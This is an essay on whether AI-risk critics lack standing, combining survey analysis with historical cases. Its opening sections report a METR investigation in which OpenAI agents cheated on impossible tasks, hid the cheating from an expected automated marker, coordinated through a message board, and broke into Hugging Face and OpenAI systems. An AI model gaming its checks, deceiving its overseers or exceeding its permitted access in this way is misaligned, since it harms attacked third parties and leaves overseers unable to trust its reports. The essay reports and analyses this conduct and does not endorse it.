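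The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the permitted route. Agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the task. They also concluded that an automated marker would read their records and reject any answer reached improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to disguise the cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the marking worked. But OpenAI had not set up a check of their records, and they could have passed by handing in the data.

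This is hard to describe without mentioning goals. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and more time left, which then organised the work of hundreds of agents. Some agents gave up their chance of passing to gather information for the rest. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Yet when it began, 533 agents had been using the main message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a version of the report on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

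This evidence has limits. METR studied only the agents that found the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so its figures don't show what the others would have done. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it points out every cut that matters to its conclusions.

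### Doing what they were designed to do

The computer scientist Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their research on neural networks. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames the sandboxes (the closed environments that should have contained the agents), which he calls leaky and horribly designed, and considers such incidents "totally preventable". Edesess had said something similar about the Bing chatbot.

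METR's account mostly supports LeCun on containment. The agents communicated through an internal service that, as METR understands it, was not designed to keep its users apart. For at least one of the two models involved, OpenAI had deliberately turned off filters that would probably have blocked many of the steps in the attack. Many of the tasks were impossible, so many agents could succeed only by cheating. OpenAI could have decided differently on any of these points.

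LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is harder to accept. If he means that they followed their instructions, METR's account contradicts him, since the instructions allowed only one route and the agents knew that the attack lay outside it. He may instead mean that they did what their training had rewarded, which could be true. One researcher told METR that in certain cases OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other so readily. But METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for investigations into, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular rounds of reinforcement learning.

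Even if LeCun is right about training, that is only mildly reassuring, because it would mean that OpenAI had rewarded something it didn't want and had found out when its agents broke into another company.

If the fault lay entirely with the containment and the choice of tasks, the incident would not support the fear that an AI system might turn on its makers for reasons of its own. But the risk of a major cyberattack would remain, because companies could keep building poor containment while their agents became more capable. Such an attack would meet California's definition of catastrophic risk if it did more than a billion dollars of damage. METR did not assess the damage at Hugging Face, so we can't tell from its report how close this incident came to that threshold.

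The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management. *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an opinion column in Perfil, points out that Bessent and LeCun draw opposite conclusions from the same diagnosis. LeCun infers that there is nothing to be afraid of, while Bessent infers that companies must answer for what their agents do. Bessent's inference is better because preventable failures can still do harm, just as car crashes kill people even though most are preventable.

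METR's account still supports a stronger conclusion, that when some of the most advanced agents of 2026 couldn't succeed within their instructions, many knowingly violated them. This is evidence about propensity, one of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control. It is also the kind of real-world evidence that Amodei had found missing a year earlier.

The agents' behavior is not evidence that they wanted power over people. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change under a misleading description. When agents discussed tampering with their own records, they were trying to fool the automated marker. The investigators didn't examine whether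 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident "a major warning shot" and said that it might be the last one people get. The findings support her description of the incident, but records from one week in July aren't enough to confirm or rule out her forecast about later systems.

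How much the incident should change someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on their reasons for it. A person who thought the risk was tiny because agents follow clear instructions has lost that reason, but someone who thought it was tiny because no AI system could overpower humanity has much less cause to change their mind.

### Switching them off

People can turn off the computers that models run on. On 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day, and after the attack OpenAI deactivated the model responsible for most of it. If people could always shut models down in time, nobody would have to fear a permanent loss of control or a resulting extinction. The rebuttal wouldn't cover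 harm done before the shutdown, such as the theft of data or the release of a virus.

People can use the switch only if they know that something is wrong. Ball argued that an AI system couldn't gather the means to conquer the world without people noticing. In this case, people noticed, but late and partly by luck. Agents first gained full control of one of OpenAI's internal systems on 26 June. OpenAI opened a security investigation on 5 July, after the agents had used the system so heavily that it failed.

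OpenAI then did much of what the rebuttal recommends. It paused some tests and replaced the system with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again. OpenAI also reports that agents broke into more of its own systems between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI switched the agents back on because it thought it had dealt with the problem, and nothing here suggests that it was unable to stop them.

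The rebuttal is therefore fairly strong for present systems running on their developer's machines. It would be weaker if thieves had copied a model's weights to computers elsewhere, or if a hospital depended on a model so heavily that turning it off would endanger patients. In the hospital's case, the off switch would still work, but people would have a strong reason not to use it.

### The same charge against sceptics

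People who doubt that AI is very capable get a similar reply. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to any coherent set of existing or near-term technologies. The political scientist Yascha Mounk complains in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that respected media outlets fail to grapple with the importance of AI. He accuses them of not paying attention, which is different from showing that a sceptic has made a technical mistake.

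Some sceptics do make mistakes that anyone can check. If someone still repeats Ball's early 2024 claim that language models can't carry out detailed plans, it is fair to point to the agents of July 2026, which divided large projects into parts, assigned an owner to each and worked on them for days.

But the same records also support a sceptic who accepts the correction. The agents worked for days to get past a check that didn't exist. One announced the wrong time for the next wave of system resets. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that helped METR with its analysis overlooked a large amount of data, and in another case reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Showing that a sceptic is wrong about planning doesn't prove that AI is about to replace human researchers, just as correcting a critic's account of training doesn't prove that AI is safe.

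LeCun is himself sceptical about current AI, and he accuses its builders of ignorance, saying that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have, and that it isn't clever enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives his remarks. Few people who fear losing control of AI would dispute his last point, because they mostly worry about later systems. His argument about those systems relies on a forecast that AI will improve gradually in many fields, so that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear. He may be right, but a critic who fully understands how language models work could still expect faster progress.

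## Whether concern about AI risk is an outsiders' view

People who say critics misunderstand AI often add that those who understand it are not worried. Surveys can test this claim. If fear of AI came mainly from not knowing how the technology works, it should be rare among the researchers who publish on it.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show in 2016 that concern about AI risk was rare among AI researchers. He polled fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society that gives that title to distinguished AI researchers. He asked when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human minds at almost everything. Of the 80 who answered, about two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never come. MIT Technology Review published his results under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent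 AI is a Threat to Humanity".

Allan Dafoe, who studies the politics of AI, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied in the same magazine. They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right, because fellows who expected it in 2050 would have given the same answer whether they thought it would be harmless or deadly.

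### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed much larger groups about the danger itself. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the number of respondents in each round so far: 352 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023, and 1,580 in December 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, which surveyed people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,321 answered a general question about how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

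In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts had emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% in little more than a year, but researchers' views changed much less. Across all three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. The median jumped because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question gave at least 10%, so the median was the next popular answer down, 5%. Once that share passed one half, the median became 10%.

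Concern has not risen steadily either. In every round up to 2023, participants also estimated the probability that AI's long-run effects would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction) if machines came to outdo people at every task. The median estimate was 5% each time, but between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of participants who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

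Still, on each of these measures more than a third of the researchers who answered put the chance of something like human extinction at 10% or higher. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. If the concern came mainly from ignorance of the technology, experienced researchers should be clearly less worried than beginners.

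### Who answers the surveys

The obvious objection is that nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's (2024) *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* raised the same objection when the results of the 2023 round came out, in which 15% responded. She argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

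With a 10% response rate, the true share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more could in principle be anywhere from about 5% (if none of the others agreed) to about 95% (if all of them did). To get a more realistic range, write *s* for the true share and suppose that worried researchers are *k* times as likely to respond as the rest. The share in the survey will then be

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*).

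In the latest survey, 51% of the researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If researchers this worried were three times as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be about 26%. If the others were three times as likely to respond, it would be about 76%. Even at 26%, the concern would be a minority view, but too many researchers would share it to call it an outsiders' view.

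Nobody knows how large the bias is. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups of researchers they compared responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out a bias, because the opinions about extinction of those who didn't respond are unknown. Grace later wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to answer criticisms of the method, which she thinks have led people to underrate the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility of a bias in the other direction, since such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

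An event at Harvard University shows how much self-selection can affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the audience's answers to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are probably far more worried than most. AI Impacts at least chose whom to invite based on where they had published, so it did not start with a group that had sought out the subject.

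The surveys have another gap, which matters more for the lack-of-standing reply. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest round probably has too few researchers from the companies that train the leading models, because it invited researchers from conferences where these companies now publish less. Most people who give the reply are thinking of those companies when they mention people who understand AI. The companies' employees could be more worried than academics because they see the newest systems first, or less worried because they chose to build those systems and profit from them.

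The surveys are most likely to miss employees of AI companies, some of whom published a letter in July 2026. Like the May 2023 statement on extinction, the letter can show that some insiders are concerned, but not how common their view is. A list of signatories doesn't distinguish colleagues who disagreed from those who never saw the letter or were afraid to sign it. A survey with a poor response rate is still better for estimating a proportion, because it also counts people who say they aren't worried.

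### What the questions ask

Researchers' forecasts can change a lot with the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two dates ought to be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. In the latest round of the survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098.

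Even the form of the answer affected the forecasts. Some participants named the year by which the chance for tasks would reach 50%, and others gave the chance for particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first method and 34 years away under the second.

The answers about extinction vary less. In 2023, the medians for the three versions of the question were all 5% or 10%, close to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. One version asked only about catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The general version covered every way in which AI might destroy or disempower humanity, so its answers should have been at least as high. But 51% of those asked the narrower version gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general one. This gap could be chance, since different people answered each version, but it would still be unwise to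 treat any of these percentages as a careful calculation.

Some participants disliked the questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American in January 2024 that he regretted taking part, because the survey focused on extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. His complaint is partly fair, since a participant who had never thought about the subject still had to write down a number, and 5% is a natural choice for someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". However, a participant who wrote 0% may also have given the subject little thought.

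Surveys that don't prompt participants about extinction get different results. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results, because someone can put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts found a similar order of priorities when it offered a list of concerns. In the latest round, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

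Grace and colleagues collect several other surveys, whose results also depend heavily on the questions asked. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI specialists put the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. One would expect lower answers to that question than in the AI Impacts surveys, because it had a deadline and did not count disempowerment.

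None of these surveys shows that most AI researchers expect a catastrophe. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of participants thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

### What researchers think of other people's fears

In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked 671 participants how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely", while only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". The 2022 results were similar. This is the best evidence in the surveys for people who give the lack-of-standing reply, because more than half of these researchers agree that the public's concerns come largely from misunderstanding.

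Yet around half of the researchers in the same survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. A researcher can think that most people get their fears from films about killer robots and still have her own reasons for concern.

The public is also more pessimistic about AI than experts are in some respects. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. Many outsiders who have no view on extinction still expect AI to do more harm than good, and the experts mostly disagree with them.

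Researchers also divide over the mechanism that worries the best-known critics. Participants in 2023 judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of 11 traits, such as being open to manipulation by users trying to get past the systems' safeguards. The median participant rated only one trait, taking actions to gain power, as less likely than not. Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is essential to a prominent argument that AI could cause extinction. A researcher who thinks it unlikely can still give a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe, because AI might seek power anyway and because people might misuse AI that doesn't.

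The participants were more worried about a related problem. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that people who use advanced AI will get exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems.

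This gap between what researchers say and what they do also appears in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), in which an academic AI researcher describes a meeting that the safety organisation FAR.AI held in October 2026, where the academics were reluctant to speculate about the future. The essay attributes this caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Some AI researchers, when asked, say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, but they seem to carry on with their lives as before. Their public silence is therefore poor evidence that they see no danger. But if they firmly believed their own answers, one would expect more of them to act differently.

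Researchers can share the concern and still disagree about policy. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. But when asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A critic who cites these researchers in support of a pause overstates how much they agree.

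### Newer panels and polls

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents estimates that are in some ways more alarming. They come from 272 AI experts surveyed in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds, usually after seeing how the others answered. The experts considered 24 risks, including false information, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and competition that leads developers to cut corners. They judged that 18 of these risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

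That sounds like a prediction of near-certain disaster. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

The definition of catastrophe explains part of this. An outcome could count if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. An expert who expected a costly series of cyberattacks but no deaths could therefore give a high answer. The risks also aren't independent, since the same attack might count both as a cyberattack and as a result of dangerous capabilities.

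The study is good evidence that specialists' concerns go well beyond loss of control, but weak evidence about extinction, a far more extreme outcome than its definition required. A Delphi panel also isn't a random sample of a profession, and its members may converge because they learn from one another or merely because they conform. The experts thought that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to these risks, but that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. On this view, the lack-of-standing reply would exclude the people most exposed to the harm.

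Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results of an October 2026 poll by the online publication Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and only 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good.

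This poll is too small to be strong evidence, and "somewhat plausible" is much weaker than "likely". But it is more recent than the AI Impacts survey, whose participants answered in December 2024, long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its results don't suggest that AI researchers have stopped worrying since then.

### Whether unworried researchers know the arguments

Some AI researchers may be unworried because they have examined the case for catastrophic risk and rejected it, while others may never have come across that case. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which is more common. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.

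Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about 10%. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Safety researchers made up only 9%, eight to ten people, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

The participants said how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety concepts included instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to share some subgoals, and Hinton's warning about subgoals is based on it. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people in charge of them.

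Many participants didn't know these terms. Of the whole group, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, as had 70% of academics. For scalable oversight, the figures were 58% and 63%. Even for the alignment problem, the figure was a third of the whole group.

Field's abstract overstates the experts' ignorance. It reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and an unspecified part of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

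The participants then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They were divided on some of them. 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, and 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Several participants must therefore have thought both that people overstate the risks and that researchers should be concerned about them.

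People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to be less likely to think the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity go with about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 members, so 15% is about four people.

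Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. His results are consistent with this, but they also fit other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the concern may come before the reading. The few safety researchers may also account for much of the negative correlation between familiarity and scepticism. They know the safety concepts best, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry professionals. Their answers would produce a negative correlation in the whole group even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

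Field ran an experiment that could have helped to separate these explanations. He randomly assigned each participant to read a passage by Russell on the dangers of AI, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on technological risk, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards the participants seemed slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is much less than a course in AI safety. Even so, one might have expected a clearer effect if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle to concern.

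People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most participants didn't know the term instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Similarly, 44% of the academics in the survey had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a method for describing how many uncertain quantities depend on one another, but that isn't a good reason to conclude that they couldn't judge machine learning. Dismissing a sceptic merely for not knowing the vocabulary of AI safety is an example of the courtier's reply.

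Field's findings also give some support to the complaint that critics lack technical knowledge. The safety researchers in his study were less familiar than other participants with some machine-learning concepts, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields. More generally, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning and engineering. Field's explanation is that they are thinking about future systems rather than the faults of existing ones. That may be why they haven't needed this knowledge, but it doesn't show that they could do without it. An argument about future systems usually relies on a claim about how today's will develop, and an engineer may be better placed to notice when that claim is wrong.

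### Whether the researchers are right to worry

The surveys are much better evidence of whether researchers share the concern than of whether the danger is real. They show that a substantial minority of AI researchers, and perhaps half, think AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying or permanently disempowering humanity. So a builder can't explain the concern away as ignorance of how AI works, because many researchers who know how it works share it.

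AI researchers may be concerned because they exaggerate the power of their own field, or because they picked up the concern from colleagues and newspapers like everybody else. Grace and colleagues themselves say that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth. The 1,580 answers are also not 1,580 separate pieces of evidence if most of the participants have heard the same few arguments.

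By the Bayesian rule for testimony, researchers' concern is evidence of danger only if they would be less likely to feel it in a world where AI was safe. That is plausible when the concern comes from experiments, since people who study agents would presumably worry less if agents had always followed their instructions. It is less plausible when the concern comes from a general argument about very intelligent machines, which researchers could have found just as convincing if it were wrong. Likewise, a researcher's lack of worry is better evidence of safety if they have tested how agents behave under pressure than if they have never thought about the question.

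Anyone who defers to the surveys has to accept all of their findings. In the latest AI Impacts round, about three-quarters of the participants put the chance of catastrophe below 25%. They agree neither with critics who regard extinction as nearly certain nor with Jensen Huang's "0% chance".

A percentage on a survey records a researcher's opinion without the reasons for it. One researcher may write 10% because she has watched models deceive their testers, and another may write it because he can't imagine what the world will look like in 50 years. Both answers count equally towards the median, but only hers is based on evidence that other people could examine.

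## What a critic's technical errors do to the conclusion

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so a mistake in a critic's reasoning doesn't prove her conclusion false. A hiker may say that a fly agaric is poisonous because all red mushrooms are. His reason is wrong, since some red mushrooms are edible, but the fly agaric is still poisonous. When a critic publishes a long technical argument, readers will probably find mistakes in it, and builders are tempted to reject her conclusion as soon as the first one is found.

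A critic's technical error may remove an essential claim, one the argument needs to reach its conclusion. If the hiker had no other reason, his companions are left with what they already knew about mushrooms. The error may also show that the critic is unreliable, which gives listeners less reason to believe the claims they can't check.

Suppose a pamphlet against a new pesticide makes 40 factual claims. A reader checks ten, chosen at random, and finds three wrong. She should expect about nine of the other 30 to be wrong. She can't draw that conclusion if the manufacturer chose the ten, because its staff would have picked the weakest. The kind of error also matters. Three misspelled names suggest haste. Three mistakes in converting doses, all of which make the pesticide look more toxic, are a reason to distrust every other dose in the pamphlet, though not its quotations from the company's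 letters.

### Testing whether a claim is essential

A reader can find out how an error affects a conclusion by taking the claim exactly as the critic worded it and replacing it with the best available correction. The reader can then check whether other evidence repairs the argument, and work out the conclusion again.

Imagine a critic who says that a chemical plant has a 50% chance of a serious gas leak during its lifetime. If it leaks, she puts the chance that the alarm fails at 40%, and if both happen, she puts the chance that the gas kills someone in the nearby town at 30%. Her estimate of the risk from this sequence is

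0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

The plant's engineers show that she misread the wind records and that the last figure should be 10%. The estimate becomes

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

Her argument still supports a conclusion that the risk exceeds 1%, but not one that it exceeds 5%. Her first two figures multiply to 0.2, so the last figure must be above 5% for the weaker conclusion and above 25% for the stronger one, and neither requires it to be exactly 30%. If the town's threshold for acting is 1%, the engineers have found a real mistake, but it doesn't change what the town should do.

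The engineers would be wrong to stop after refuting the 30%, as though the correct figure were zero. They should also look for mistakes that made the risk seem too small, which they would miss if they checked only for exaggeration. If the plant's maintenance records showed that the chance of a leak was 80%, for example, the estimate would rise from 2% to 3.2%.

The critic may be able to repair the stronger conclusion. Suppose she finds good evidence of a separate 4% chance that a spill into the river kills someone. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is

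1 − 0.98 × 0.96 ≈ 0.059,

so the total risk exceeds 5% after all. But the river is a new argument, and its evidence needs checking too.

### Hubert Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought AI researchers were promising far too much; he wasn't warning of danger. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, recruited him through his brother Stuart to evaluate its AI programme, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon headed. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

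In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He blamed it on the way digital computers handle information. Someone betting on a horse can take account of a quarrel between the jockey and the owner without first listing every fact that might matter. He argued that a computer would have to either examine all such facts one by one and never finish, or leave some out. He concluded that digital computers could handle checkers and simple logic, could get only a little way with chess and go, and could not properly translate ordinary language. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that significant progress beyond it would need an entirely different kind of computer.

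Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, bluntly argued that Hubert Dreyfus lacked the technical knowledge to criticize the field. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus "knows nothing about the technical issues and barely understands the language used". But he also identified specific mistakes. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and he took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the time, without considering what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

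The last of these mistakes concerned an essential claim. Dreyfus accepted that chess and checkers differ only in degree, but thought the difference became one of kind in practice. Papert suggested that a player has about 7 legal moves on average in checkers and 30 in chess. A program that looks six moves ahead therefore faces 7⁶, or about 118,000, sequences in checkers and 30⁶, or 729 million, in chess. That was a forbidding number in 1965. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it could have examined that many in about four seconds.

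In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to a program by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt. Papert, who says he arranged the game, reported that the program had "very roundly trounced" Dreyfus. Simon, quoted by Chess Programming Wiki, remembered the game as "a real cliffhanger" between two weak players. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves with a single comment, Dreyfus's statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

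He was right about that sentence, which comes from a review of the programs that existed in 1965. It may even have been true. ChessBase describes progress as slow until Greenblatt's breakthrough, although Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* credits an earlier MIT program with beating amateurs by 1962. Later retellings overstated his report. In Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus asserts that no program could defeat a ten-year-old, but he had reported only that a ten-year-old beat one particular program in 1960. Greenblatt, in an oral history excerpted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, recalled him as saying something like "computers will never be any good for chess". Anyone who wants to correct a critic's claim has to find the original first.

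Still, Dreyfus's defence covered only the one sentence. Elsewhere in the paper he had made a prediction about chess, and the game was only modest evidence against it because he was a poor player. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a "rank amateur" in his later book. But Greenblatt's program also entered human tournaments in 1967 and earned a rating of 1400, which the Computer History Museum compares to a good high-school player. The program ran on the kind of computer that Dreyfus thought was close to its limit.

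Dreyfus's forecast for digital computers was wrong. They have since beaten the best human players at chess and go, and they translate well enough that millions of people rely on them. His doubts about symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by writing explicit rules for manipulating symbols, have held up better. Language models learn from examples, which is how Dreyfus thought people learn to use language. But in a table of intelligent activities and the programs suited to them, he entered "None" for using language. His doubts about explicit rules were also wrong for chess, since Deep Blue relied mainly on searching through moves and on scoring rules that people had written and adjusted.

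Dreyfus accepted that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour, and said he wasn't arguing that this was impossible for a computer.

According to Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, people now cite Dreyfus as the philosopher who predicted AI's current difficulties. He deserves credit for seeing how hard it would be to write down everyday understanding as rules. But he didn't foresee digital machines that acquire much of that understanding without anyone writing the rules, so he can hardly have predicted what would go wrong with them.

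Papert said his memo was "not a debate about Dreyfus' conclusions". He wanted to show that Dreyfus erred too often for readers to rely on his judgement of what programs could do, and Papert's examples support that. But the examples were no reason to believe Simon's forecast, whose deadline had passed two months before the date on the memo. Dreyfus was right to doubt the forecast, and a reader who rejected everything he said because of his mistakes about programming would have been wrong about it.

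### Ralph Nader and the Corvair

Ralph Nader was a lawyer with no engineering degree when he published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to look into his life, and its president apologised for this before a Senate committee in 1966. The book's first chapter was about the company's Chevrolet Corvair, which had its engine at the back. In the 1960–63 models, each rear wheel sat on a half-axle that pivoted near the middle of the car, so the outer wheel could tuck under the body in a hard turn. Nader claimed that this made the car prone to skid out of control and roll over.

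In July 1972, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US government's car safety agency, published its own comparison of a 1963 Corvair with other small cars, including the Ford Falcon, Plymouth Valiant and Volkswagen Beetle. Its engineers concluded that the early Corvair did not have an abnormal potential for loss of control or rollover, and that it handled at least as well as some of its contemporaries. Nader disputed the tests.

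If the agency was right, Nader was wrong to present the Corvair as exceptionally dangerous even by the standards of its time. The finding is weaker evidence against his claim that the suspension could cause an accident, because a car can be as stable as its competitors and still roll over in a turn that a better-designed car would get through. General Motors itself revised the suspension for 1964 and replaced it for 1965.

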